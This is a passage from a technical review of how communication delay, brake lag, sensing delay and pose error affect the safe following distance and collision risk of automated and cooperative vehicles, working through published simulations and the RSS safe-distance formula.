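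With τ = 0.5 s, k = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.1 s, the headway must exceed 0.733 s. Without messages, k is zero and the bound is 1.0 s. At 25 m/s, the messages shorten the required gap by 6.7 m. In a simulation with twelve following cars, spacing errors grew along the line at a headway of 0.65 s but not at 0.75 s.

### A shared budget for brake and communication delay

The benefit shrinks as the messages get older. For the same lag and gain, the bound is:

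| Communication delay | Shortest headway | Gap at 25 m/s, without d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.667 s | 16.7 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.733 s | 18.3 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.833 s | 20.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 25.0 m |
| 0.8 s | 1.2 s | 30.0 m |

When ℓ equals τ, the numerator becomes 2τ(1 + k). The factor 1 + k cancels, leaving 2τ, the same bound as without messages. If the messages arrive any later, the car needs a longer headway than if it ignored them.

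Engineers therefore cannot set a limit for communication delay without knowing the brake delay. For a headway of 0.8 s and k = 0.5, the brake delay τ plus half the communication delay ℓ must stay below 0.6 s. A car with a brake delay of 0.5 s can accept messages less than 0.2 s old, but if its brake delay rises to 0.55 s, the limit falls to 0.1 s. Adding 0.1 s of brake delay reduces the remaining margin as much as adding 0.2 s of communication delay.

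Faster brakes allow a shorter gap, but messages must then arrive sooner to be useful. If the pure delay and time constant of de Haan and colleagues' test car together act roughly like a single lag of 0.22 s, the lower bound on the gap without messages is about 0.43 s. Messages would reduce it only if they arrived in less than 0.22 s.

### What the bound leaves out

The model assumes that all cars have the same lag, gains and headway, and that their own sensors measure gap and speed instantly and without error. It also assumes that messages arrive after a constant delay and never get lost, and that the brakes can deliver any deceleration the controller commands. In the simulation, the front car's acceleration never exceeded 0.5 m/s², so the test did not include an emergency stop.

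A headway just above the bound also leaves little choice of gains. For a headway of 0.75 s, Ma and colleagues chose k_v = 0.67 and k_p = 0.014. With these gains, a car 5 m too close but traveling at the same steady speed as the vehicle ahead would brake at only 0.07 m/s². Such weak braking helps keep the line of cars smooth, but it would do little to restore a dangerously short gap.

The bound is derived from a condition that limits the overall size of an error over time but not its peak, and a collision can depend on the peak. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) simulated five vehicles that were string stable when measured by overall error size, but possibly not when measured by peak error. Their spacing showed small overshoots, which may also have come from noise in the simulated measurements.

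### The 2025 result for pure delay

The 2024 bound applies when the car's response to a command builds up gradually. In *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway* (September 2025), Ma, Pagilla and Darbha considered a car that does nothing for τ seconds and then carries out the command in full. They proved that suitable gains exist whenever the headway exceeds 2τ without messages or 2τ/(1 + k) with messages that arrive instantly. These limits are the same as for gradual build-up, so an engineer who knows only the largest possible τ does not need to know which model fits the car better.

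For τ = 0.5 s and k = 0.5, the minimum headway is 0.667 s. In simulations with ten following cars, errors grew at a headway of 0.6 s but not at 0.7 s. Without messages between cars, errors grew at 0.9 s but not at 1.2 s. Receiving data from r cars ahead lowers the minimum to 4τ/((1 + r)(1 + rk)), which is 0.31 s for three cars with k = 0.2 and the same τ.

The paper contains no vehicle data. It also does not combine a pure delay with late messages, so it does not prove the 0.733 s bound for a car whose brakes have a pure delay. It proves that headways above the bound can work, but not that every shorter headway fails.

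### A late response to a car that cuts in

These bounds assume that each car keeps following the same vehicle. When another car cuts in, the gap shrinks at once, and the software may need a few tenths of a second to notice. Zhang and colleagues simulated this situation using control settings fitted to data from commercial cruise control. During the sensing delay, the simulated car keeps responding to the vehicle it was following. If that vehicle is pulling away, the car may even accelerate toward the one that cut in.

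In the main test, the original vehicle ahead was 5 m beyond the desired gap and 5 m/s faster than the follower. The new vehicle cut in with a gap up to 5 m shorter than desired and a speed up to 5 m/s below the follower's, then slowed at 2 m/s² for two seconds. The follower braked at its maximum rate as soon as it detected the new vehicle. Zhang and colleagues repeated each cut-in with 50 control settings.

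Without a sensing delay, no collisions occurred in the simulated cut-ins. A delay of 0.3 s raised the mean collision probability to 0.1, but the probability varied widely between cut-ins. It was 0.8 when the gap was 5 m too short and the vehicle cutting in was 5 m/s slower, but only 0.02 when the gap was 3 m too short and the vehicle 3 m/s slower. There were no collisions when the vehicle was less than 2 m/s slower. The mean gives each simulated cut-in equal weight, regardless of how often it happens in real traffic, so it does not estimate how often cars would crash.

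The effect of the delay also depended on whether the vehicle that cut in then slowed down. In one comparison, a 0.3 s delay led to a collision probability of 0.82 if the vehicle slowed and 0.19 if it did not. Testing the delay only with cut-ins where the vehicle does not slow would therefore underestimate the risk.

The collisions occurred even though all 50 settings were stable with the delay, meaning that a single car would eventually return to its desired gap after a disturbance. All 334 fitted settings were stable without a sensing delay, but only 208 remained stable with a delay of 0.3 s.

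Predicting the cut-in can make up for the delay. Starting to respond 0.6 s earlier reduced the mean collision probability from 0.1 to 0.01. Starting 0.3 s earlier canceled the delay in detecting the new vehicle but did not prevent every collision, because the car's information about the original vehicle was still late. Zhang and colleagues left out false predictions because they reasoned that these do not increase collision risk. That may be true of collisions with the vehicle ahead, but braking for a cut-in that never happens could endanger the traffic behind.

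### False braking against late braking

Werling and colleagues, in their paper on the safety methods behind BMW's traffic-jam system, give an example in which the need to avoid false braking delays real braking. The vehicle ahead steers around another that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car must detect the stopped vehicle and brake. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

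The car in the example has three separate detection channels, based on camera, radar and lidar. Each requests emergency braking if an object is closer than a calculated safe distance, and the car brakes when two channels request it. A single false or missed detection therefore cannot trigger or prevent emergency braking. However, braking starts only after the second request, so early detection by one sensor alone does not make the car brake sooner.

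Each channel also filters out brief changes in its readings (debouncing), for example by waiting for several readings in a row to show an object. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings per second and one in a thousand contains a false object. Acting on single readings would produce 36 false alarms an hour. If the errors were independent, requiring three false readings in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every 28,000 hours. In practice, false detections often persist from one reading to the next, so the improvement would be smaller.

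Waiting for two more readings takes at least 0.2 s, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 m. If the car then braked at 7 m/s² but had 3.3 m too little room to stop, it would hit the object at about 25 km/h. The wait is longer if the sensor sometimes misses the real object. With a 90 percent chance of detection in each reading, three detections in a row take 3.7 readings on average, compared with 1.1 for a single detection.

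When Werling and colleagues simulated the example 100,000 times, the injury risk from this one situation was about ten times the total budget for all situations. High speed contributed most to the risk because it lengthened the braking distance and was associated with later detection. More accurate brake control would have made little difference.

Debouncing caused most of the delay, but Werling and colleagues ruled out removing it because the car would then brake falsely too often. The example assumes that a partly blocked lane occurs only once in 50 hours of driving, whereas a false detection can occur at any time. They also rejected a lower speed limit for the whole system because drivers could then use the system much less often.

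Their solution, based on data from real traffic, was to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The data showed that vehicles stopped partly in the car's lane because the neighboring lane was congested. Driving slower in this situation can reduce the stopping distance more than faster detection does. With a total delay of 0.5 s and the same brakes, reducing the speed from 60 to 50 km/h shortens the stopping distance by about 7 m, roughly twice as much as removing 0.2 s of confirmation time.

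## Delayed messages and shared positions between vehicles

Vehicles exchange messages for two main purposes. In a line of cars, each car broadcasts its position, speed and acceleration so the car behind can brake or accelerate at almost the same time. In shared perception, vehicles and roadside units send each other what their sensors detect, so a car can slow down for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck.

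The headway bound in the previous section gives the message age beyond which a following car gains nothing from the messages, but not the age at which delayed messages cause a crash. Researchers who study crashes usually inject long delays. The survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) lists a maximum latency of 100 ms for warnings about slow vehicles and wrong-way drivers. The experiments below delay messages by up to 3 s, as an overloaded network or an attacker might.

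### How delay and pose error misplace an object

A car's sensors measure an object's position relative to the car. To share that position with other vehicles, the software combines the measurement with an estimate of the car's own position and heading. The shared position can be wrong because it is out of date or because that estimate is inaccurate.

A late message, like a late satellite fix, misplaces a moving object by the object's speed times the delay. A parked car still appears in the right place, but a car crossing at 15 m/s appears 3 m behind its true position when the message is 0.2 s old.

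A pose error displaces everything the sender reports, including parked cars. If the sender's position is off by e meters and its heading by θ radians, an object r meters away from it shifts by up to

displacement = e + rθ

With pose errors of 0.6 m in position and 0.6° in heading, an object 50 m from the sender can appear 1.1 m out of place. Delay and pose error together displace the crossing car by up to 4.1 m, though the two displacements partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

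If the message includes a timestamp and the object's speed, the receiver can correct most of the error caused by the delay by projecting the object's position forward to the present. It cannot correct the error in the sender's pose estimate this way, because the size of that error is unknown.

In a line of cars, each car sends its own position, speed and acceleration to the car behind. A late message places the car ahead too far back, so the gap looks shorter than it is, which is a safe error. The danger comes from the outdated speed and acceleration. Suppose two cars are both traveling at 10 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s² when the front one starts to brake at 3 m/s². If its messages arrive 1 s late and the follower copies the acceleration they report, the follower speeds up for another second. The follower is then traveling at 12 m/s and the front car at 7 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by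 2.5 m. With a delay of 2 s, the gap shrinks by 10 m before the first message about the braking arrives.

### A real car behind a simulated one

In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026) tested message delays with a real electric car on a 230 m test lane. A roadside computer simulated the car ahead and sent that car's messages to the real one by radio. The researchers first flooded the roadside radio unit with false network traffic to see how late the messages could become. They measured delays of about 0.1 to 2 s, then injected delays based on those measurements into the driving tests.

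The simulated car repeatedly sped up and slowed down, following a scaled-down part of a standard US driving cycle. The researchers ran 13 delay scenarios with two cars and 13 with three, and the real car was always second in line. They varied the length of the delay and when it began.

The study compared three controllers. With status sharing, each message contained the front car's current position, speed and acceleration, and the follower treated the acceleration as constant. With intention sharing, the message also contained the front car's planned motion for the next 16 s, in steps of 0.5 s. A delay-aware version of intention sharing used the message's timestamp to skip the part of the plan that had already passed. If the plan ran out, this version treated the front car as stopped.

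| Controller | Speed-tracking error | Typical gap | Control effort | Trials with a collision, per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status sharing | −9.3 to +92.9% | −44.4 to −2.9% | +12.6 to +101.6% | 7 |
| Intention sharing | 0 to +4.8% | −0.3 to +2.7% | +2.5 to +76.0% | 0 |
| Delay-aware intention sharing | −14.8 to +1.3% | −21.9 to 0% | +9.0 to +109.4% | 0 |

Each percentage is the change from the same controller's run without a delay. The researchers recorded a collision when the smallest gap fell below the distance at which the bumpers would touch. With status sharing, collisions occurred at delays above about 1 s. The two versions of intention sharing kept similar smallest gaps even with a delay of 2 s.

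Sharing a plan helps because the following car can learn about braking before it happens. If the front car planned two seconds ago to slow down now, a two-second-old message still contains that information. The additional timestamp check brought no clear benefit in this test. Gupta and colleagues designed the delay-aware version to favor larger gaps, but its typical gap shrank by up to 21.9 percent, and in the worst case its control effort rose more than that of the other two controllers.

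The front car followed a fixed speed pattern, so the test did not include a sudden change of plan. If a car brakes for a child running into the road, its earlier messages would not include that braking, and the car behind would be no better informed than with status sharing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that collisions remain possible during unexpected emergency maneuvers.

The 1 s limit for status sharing also applies only to a car that relies entirely on messages. The real car had a lidar, but lidar cannot detect a simulated vehicle. On the road, the car's own sensors would detect the shrinking gap, probably well before the late message arrived.

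### When a delay starts and how long it lasts

An earlier simulation study, *ComFASE* (Malik, Maleki and colleagues, 2022), varied the timing of delays much more finely. It simulated a line of four cars whose speed rose and fell about every five seconds. The study delayed all messages to and from the second car by 0.2 to 3.0 s, for periods of 1 to 30 s, starting at 25 different points in the speed cycle. Of the 11,250 runs, 5,923 (53 percent) ended in a collision.

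Longer message delays caused more collisions up to about 2.2 s, after which the number hardly changed. The number also leveled off once messages had been delayed for about 4 s of the run. Most runs ended in a collision if the delay began while the front car was accelerating hard, but few did if it began when the acceleration was close to zero. When the delay began during hard acceleration, the other cars continued to act on that acceleration after the front car had begun to slow down.

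When a 2 s message delay starts suddenly, the receiver also gets nothing new for the first 2 s. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) models lost messages similarly. The follower keeps using the last desired acceleration it received, and may collide if the car ahead brakes in the meantime. The initial silence could explain why collisions leveled off in the earlier simulations, because a longer delay makes little difference once the silence lasts long enough for a follower to use up the whole distance to the car ahead.

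The researchers delayed only the second car's messages, and that car ran into the one ahead in 65.4 percent of the collisions. In the rest, the third or fourth car hit the one ahead of it, so a test that monitored only the second car would have missed about a third of the crashes.

When Malik and colleagues blocked the second car's messages for the rest of the run, all 25 runs ended in a collision. The simulated cars had no sensor to check the distance ahead, so they depended on radio more completely than any real car should. Malik and colleagues suggest adding such a sensor in future work. The 53 percent collision rate therefore applies to a line of cars without any fallback, and it weights mild delays the same as extreme ones that would be rare on the road.

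### Shared perception with late or misplaced data

*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors in shared perception affect driving. In a simulator based on CARLA, a car received data from roadside units placed 12 m ahead of it. The researchers kept only routes that the car completed without a violation with perfect perception, so the remaining failures came from perception.

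The researchers tested four ways of combining data shared between vehicles. One system shared raw sensor data, another shared finished detections, and two, F-Cooper and V2X-ViT, shared intermediate results from their neural networks. The researchers either delayed the shared data by a random 0.5 to 1.0 s or added a random error to the sender's pose, of up to 0.6 m in each direction and 0.6° in heading.

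The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations:

| System | Normal | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Finished detections | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| Own sensors only | 69.1 | unaffected | unaffected |

In three of the eight cases with an injected error, the car drove worse than it did with its own sensors alone. V2X-ViT, the best system under normal conditions, was the worst when data arrived late.

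These differences rest on few runs. All the published collision rates are multiples of 1/19, which implies 19 routes per condition. Across the four systems, collisions rose from 21 to 27 in 76 runs with the delay, and by the same amount with the pose error. Six more collisions could easily be chance, and there are too few runs to establish which system tolerates which error best.

Guo and colleagues also counted perception errors in the last 10 s of each route. They conclude that delay tends to cause more missed objects and pose error more misplaced ones. Averaging their figures for the four systems gives:

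| Errors per route | Normal | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects, routes without a violation | 52 | 62 | 55 |
| Misplaced objects, routes without a violation | 23 | 27 | 36 |
| False objects, routes without a violation | 28 | 49 | 42 |
| Missed objects, routes with a violation | 72 | 120 | 98 |
| Misplaced objects, routes with a violation | 51 | 43 | 64 |
| False objects, routes with a violation | 44 | 81 | 64 |

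The pattern is clear on routes without a violation. On routes with a violation, pose error also added many missed objects, so the distinction between the two kinds of error is not clear-cut.

Much of the difference probably comes from how far the objects are displaced and how the study counts errors. An object counts as missed if no detected box overlaps it at all, and as misplaced if the best overlap is no more than 50 percent. A car at 15 m/s moves 7.5 to 15 m during the injected delays, so its old box no longer touches it. The software has missed the car and reported a false one where the car used to be, which would explain why false objects increased so much. A sideways shift of 0.6 m leaves a car 1.8 m wide with an overlap of 50 percent, so it counts as misplaced. The same shift leaves no overlap with a pedestrian 0.5 m wide, so the pedestrian counts as missed. A delay of 0.1 s would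 mostly have produced misplaced cars too.

The mistake most strongly linked to violations under pose error occurred when the car's own sensors had located an object correctly but the software let less accurate shared data move it. Each additional mistake of this kind was associated with 16.9 percent higher odds of a violation under pose error and 13.7 percent higher odds under delay.

### Has anyone combined delay and pose error?

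Guo and colleagues injected delay and pose error only in separate runs, so their results cannot show whether one worsens the effect of the other. *CoDS* (2026), a study of shared object detection, also varied them separately, with random delays of up to 500 ms and pose noise of up to 0.6 m and 0.6°.

*CoAnchor* (2026) tested delay and pose noise together in three settings: 100 ms with 0.9 m and 0.9°, 200 ms with 0.6 m and 0.6°, and 300 ms with 0.3 m and 0.3°. Because every setting contained both errors, their separate effects can't be calculated from the main comparison. The test measured object detection on existing datasets, not driving.

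Some researchers have unintentionally tested delay and pose error together. *CoST* (2025) tested delays on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded from real vehicles, but tested pose errors on simulated data because the real recordings already contained some. Its delay results therefore include the effect of an unknown amount of pose error.

Simple geometry suggests that the two errors could compound in a detection score. A car 4.5 m long still counts as detected at the 50 percent overlap threshold if its box is up to 1.5 m too far back. At 15 m/s, a delay of 80 ms shifts the box back by 1.2 m, and a pose error might shift it back by another 0.6 m. The car would still count as detected with either error alone, but not with both. Guo and colleagues' experiment would need a fourth condition with both errors, and many more than 19 routes, to show whether driving gets worse in the same way.

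### When late shared data is worse than none

An earlier simulation shows how shared data can change from a benefit to a hazard as it ages. In *CoPEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2022), Apollo drove at about 10 m/s toward a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The pedestrian stepped out when the car was 20 m away, about 2 s from a collision. Twenty external sensing units could share their detections with the car. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination and stayed more than 0.5 m from everyone else.

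| What the car used | Successful runs, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| True positions of all objects | 100% |
| Own sensors only | 85.2% |
| Shared data, no delay | 99.8% |
| Shared data, 0.5 s late | 94.8% |
| Shared data, 1.0 s late | 64.6% |
| Shared data, 1.5 s late | 0% |

The sharp drop occurs because a longer delay leaves less distance for braking. After a delay of 0.5 s, the car is 15 m from the pedestrian and must brake at about 3.4 m/s² to stop 0.5 m short. After 1.0 s it needs 5.3 m/s², which is hard braking. After 1.5 s it needs 11.1 m/s², more than ordinary tires can usually deliver, so every run fails.

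In this scenario, sharing became worse than not sharing at a delay somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0 s. However, the simulation made late data more likely to do harm by merging the car's own detections with the shared ones and then delaying both. The car lost its up-to-date view of the road, and at 1.5 s it could not react even to a pedestrian in plain sight. A car that kept its own detections current and only supplemented them with late messages should do about as well as one without messages, unless the old data misled it.

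Piazzoni and colleagues also assumed that the software matched detections from different sources perfectly. Their simulation therefore excludes the false objects that became more common with late data in Guo and colleagues' tests, although it overstates another danger of late data.

### A small trajectory error can hide a large loss in driving

Some studies report much milder effects. *Defer to Plan* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving model that plans a path using both the car's own data and roadside data. Delaying the roadside data by 600 ms raised the average error of the planned path by only 2.34 percent, from 0.599 to 0.613 m. Pose noise at the highest setting tested, 0.6, raised the error by 4.01 percent. The researchers attribute these small increases to the model relying more on the car's own sensors when the roadside data no longer match.

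The error is the average distance between the planned path and a reference path. It does not measure whether the car would have hit anything. An increase of 1.4 cm could mean that every plan was 1.4 cm worse, which would be harmless, or that 1.4 percent of the plans were 1 m worse, which could be fatal if a pedestrian stepped out at one of those moments.

An earlier study on the same simulation platform suggests how much such an average can hide. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving*, published both the path error and the closed-loop driving score for several ways of sharing data, without injected errors:

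| Method | Average path error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| No shared data | 0.636 m | 33.8 |
| Finished detections | 0.631 m | 52.4 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.629 m | 39.4 |
| F-Cooper | 0.627 m | 44.0 |
| CoDriving | 0.619 m | 77.2 |

CoDriving, the study's own system, had a path error only 2.7 percent lower than without sharing, but its driving score was more than twice as high. Sharing finished detections gave the second-worst path error but the second-best driving score.

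Li and colleagues found that the highest setting of pose noise increased CoDriving's path error by 5.5 percent, to 0.652 m. Liu and colleagues report that with noise of 0.6 m and 0.6°, CoDriving's driving score was still 47 percent higher than without sharing. That implies the score fell by roughly a third, from 77.2 to about 50. With noise, CoDriving has a larger path error than a car with no shared data, but a clearly higher driving score. The 4.01 percent loss in *Defer to Plan* could therefore go with a large change in driving or almost none, and Li and colleagues report no driving scores with delay or noise.

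Path error can give some indication of how well a model drives. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five driving models and found that the one with the largest path error also drove worst. But *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that earlier research found no reliable correlation between path error and closed-loop driving scores. One reason, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, is that path error often penalizes a different but equally valid path. A difference of a few percent in path error is too small to support a claim about safety.

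Missing data can make an average error look better. In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026), lost messages caused one vehicle to miss slightly more objects, and its average position error fell because the average left out the objects it missed. The cross-track errors of cars that finished their routes have the same survivorship bias.

### Normal network delays and provoked emergencies

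The traffic scenario can also determine whether a delay appears harmless. *A Communication-Latency-Aware Co-Simulation Platform* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car with perfect sensors that received its throttle and brake commands from a remote computer. The delay was inside the car's control loop, as in the remote-driving tests with late video. The car started at 90 to 130 km/h on a highway.

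The researchers based the normal case on delays measured on 5G mobile networks at test sites in Shanghai and Hungary, and the abnormal case on only the slowest one percent of those delays. They ran each case in ordinary traffic and in provoked traffic, where nearby vehicles braked suddenly or cut in once they were within 50 m of the car.

In ordinary traffic, collisions were rare and none of the delays changed their frequency noticeably. In provoked traffic, the normal delays added no collisions, but the abnormal ones clearly did. The abnormal delays also raised the rate of critical cut-ins by 21 percent, counting a cut-in as critical when the car reached the other vehicle's position less than a second after it had changed lanes.

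Comfort was more sensitive to the delays. The researchers measured how much the car's acceleration fluctuated at the frequencies people feel most. In ordinary traffic, the fluctuations increased by 3.5 percent with the Shanghai delays, 19.2 percent with the Hungarian ones and 79.7 percent with the abnormal ones. Delay problems can therefore show up as jerky driving before they cause a collision.

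The result for normal delays may be too favorable. The simulation drew each control cycle's delay independently, so it rarely produced several slow messages in a row, as a congested network often would. Zhao and colleagues plan to include correlations between successive delays in later tests of abnormal delays.

The route can affect the score as much as the delay does. With timely data on the same platform, V2X-ViT scored 81.0 on the routes Guo and colleagues selected and 39.4 on the 67 routes Liu and colleagues used. The two studies also connected V2X-ViT to different driving software, so the routes may not explain the whole difference.

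### Why one test shows a smooth curve and another a crash

The same experiment can show a steady decline or an accelerating one as delay grows, depending on the measure. In the *CoPEM* simulation, each additional half second of delay brought the car about 5 m closer to the pedestrian before it detected the danger. The success rate for the same runs fell by 5 percentage points with the first half second, 30 with the next and 65 with the last, because a run fails only when the remaining distance is shorter than the car needs to stop.

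Whether the car reaches that point depends partly on what other information it has. In *ComFASE* and in Gupta and colleagues' test, a follower had no other way to detect the car ahead, so a late message led directly to late braking. *Defer to Plan* could still use current data from the car's own sensors. But those sensors offer little help with a pedestrian behind a truck, where shared perception is most valuable. Averaging over many ordinary scenes therefore overstates how well the fallback works in the few scenes that need the messages.

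A more informative test would use the hidden-pedestrian scenario and delay only the shared data, in steps of 0.1 s between 0.5 and 1.0 s. Running it with and without the car's own sensors, and recording both path error and collisions, would separate the effect of falling back on those sensors from the effect of the choice of measure.

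## From degradation curves to margins for vehicles on the road

Turning a degradation curve into a following distance requires a rule that converts delays and errors into meters. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents a widely studied rule as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving developed at the company Mobileye. Under RSS, a car must stay far enough back to stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

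### The RSS following distance

The formula assumes that the rear car behaves as badly as it plausibly could. It keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes less hard than the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_r is the deceleration the rear car can count on, and b_f is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's own braking distance, which reduces the gap needed.

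*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents the proof that this gap prevents a collision. If the front car brakes harder than the rear one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so the proof only needs to cover those two moments.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the proof does not cover a rear car with better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s when the front car starts to brake at 6 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a gap of 2.9 m, but the rear car remains faster for 2 s after it starts to brake, by which time it has gained 5.0 m on the front car. The cars would therefore collide while braking, even though their calculated stopping points do not overlap. Koopman and colleagues add a second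 condition that checks the gap at the moment when the speeds are equal.

Delays lengthen ρ, the formula's response time. Hasuo counts ρ from the moment the front car starts to brake until the rear car starts its response, so it includes the wait for the next sensor reading, the computing time and any time spent confirming a detection. Brake delay must also be added, because the formula assumes full deceleration as soon as the response time ends. Speed errors enter mainly through the squared terms, so they matter more at high speed. An error in the measured gap adds its own length to the required gap.

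The formula cannot account for a missed vehicle, because no added distance protects a car from something its software has not detected. RSS defines safe decisions on the assumption that the hardware and software work correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing mistakes separately by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object.

### Four errors in one gap

The table shows how the required gap between two cars changes when the response is slower or the measurements are wrong in the dangerous direction. Both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

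| Change | Required gap | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None (response time 0.5 s) | 30.0 m | |
| Response time 0.8 s | 40.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Own speed 1 m/s higher than measured | 34.9 m | 4.9 m |
| Front car 1 m/s slower than measured | 33.1 m | 3.1 m |
| Gap 1 m shorter than measured | 31.0 m | 1.0 m |
| All four changes | 49.9 m | 19.9 m |

The extra 0.3 s adds 10.5 m, although a car at 25 m/s covers only 7.5 m in that time. The other 3 m comes from assuming that the car keeps accelerating during that time, so it travels farther and has to brake from a higher speed. If the car kept a gap of 30.0 m but took 0.8 s to respond, it would hit the stopped car in front at about 40 km/h in this worst case.

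The four errors' separate increases total 19.5 m, nearly all of the combined 19.9 m. The other 0.4 m arises because the car travels 1 m/s faster than measured during a longer response time. An engineer who sets the margin for this maneuver by adding a distance for each error will therefore be nearly right, as in the earlier example of stopping at a line.

Errors with a common source can also partly cancel. A car may calculate the front car's speed by adding a measured speed difference to its own measured speed. If its true speed is 1 m/s higher than measured, the front car's true speed is also 1 m/s higher than calculated. The required gap grows by only 1.7 m, compared with 8.0 m if the two speeds are wrong in opposite directions.

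The braking assumed for the rear car can matter more than any of these errors. Koopman and colleagues define b_r as the rear car's minimum braking capability, while Hasuo defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable and gives 4 m/s² as an example. Lowering b_r from 6 to 4 m/s² in the example raises the required gap from 30.0 to 58.2 m.

### How much road space the errors cost

In *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang and Wei (2018) used a similar formula to calculate how many cars fit on 10 km of straight two-lane road if each travels at 100 km/h or more and keeps a safe gap. In their analysis, a car that relies on its own sensors must assume the worst value within its measurement error. A car that receives accurate values by radio does not need this allowance, but the message delay adds to its response time.

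Wang and Wei varied errors in speed, braking and response time, separately and together. Their conclusion about the combined effect is unclear. They write that some errors have little impact, but that "Their effects become ineligible when all of them are considered." By "ineligible," they could have meant "negligible" or "not negligible."

The table below applies the paper's equations to errors of 5 percent, the largest that Wang and Wei expect from a good perception system. Assuming a 5 m car, a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking at 9 m/s², the spacing between the centers of the two cars is 24.0 m.

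| Allowance removed | Reduction in spacing |
|---|---|
| Front car's speed | 4.4 m |
| Front car's braking | 2.3 m |
| Response time | 1.0 m |
| Car length | 0.1 m |
| All four | 8.0 m |

Together, the allowances take up a third of the spacing, so removing them would let about 50 percent more cars onto the road. Their combined effect is slightly larger than the sum of their separate effects, because the front car's speed and braking appear in the same term.

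Wang and Wei conclude that communicating cars can always drive at least as close together as cars that rely on sensors, provided the sensor estimates are cautious. This holds only if the message delay is short enough. They give communicating cars a response time of 0.4 s before adding the message delay, and in this example the advantage disappears once messages take about 0.3 s. The analysis also assumes that all cars brake equally well and that every message is reliable.

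### Adding worst cases or combining probabilities

The 49.9 m gap in the worked example covers all four errors at their worst. If the errors are random and independent, they will rarely all reach their extremes at once. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared increases gives 12 m, instead of the 19.9 m from adding them directly, and reduces the gap to about 42 m.

The shorter gap is justified only if the errors are independent and random, and a constant lag is not random. Heavy traffic can slow the software and make other vehicles harder to measure, so delay and measurement error tend to occur together. Real errors can also be far larger than a bell curve predicts, as were the errors in the satellite fixes in Kharwar's recordings.

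Worst-case addition can instead make the margin too large, as Koopman and colleagues illustrate with road conditions. They calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 1.0 g, the gap is 40.5 m. If the rear car might be on ice and manage only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m. If there is also no upper limit on the front car's braking, the gap grows to 727 m. A car that always allowed for the worst case would drive too cautiously to be useful, and other drivers would keep moving into the space ahead of it.

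Koopman and colleagues reject using probability distributions in the RSS formula, because a proof based on inputs that are only probably right loses much of its value. They also object to choosing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, because this hides the same uncertainty. Taking many more readings would make a run of bad data less likely, but a car may have to act before it has collected enough.

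Their alternative is to divide a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may drive, into many small regions they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another hills with patches of ice. Engineers prove that a gap is safe in the worst case within each region. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region. The car can err on the side of caution, for example by assuming ice before it crosses a bridge in near-freezing weather.

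Faults can also define regions, which gives degradation curves a direct use. A car that detects late camera images could switch to a region with a longer response time and a larger gap. This works only for faults the car can recognize. For example, it could miss a constant GPS lag on a straight road at steady speed and stay in the wrong region. Koopman and colleagues also leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

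Another option is to recalculate the gap continuously. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) describes a design in which one component estimates quantities such as road friction and another calculates the RSS distance from them. The gap can then shrink on dry roads without a fixed set of regions, but the calculated gap is only as reliable as the friction estimate.

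### When part of the software runs on a remote computer

Running some of the driving software on a remote computer saves energy and computing power in the car but lengthens its response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) uses the RSS formula to decide when the extra delay is acceptable. In the paper's tests, the car's path planner ran either on board or on a nearby server.

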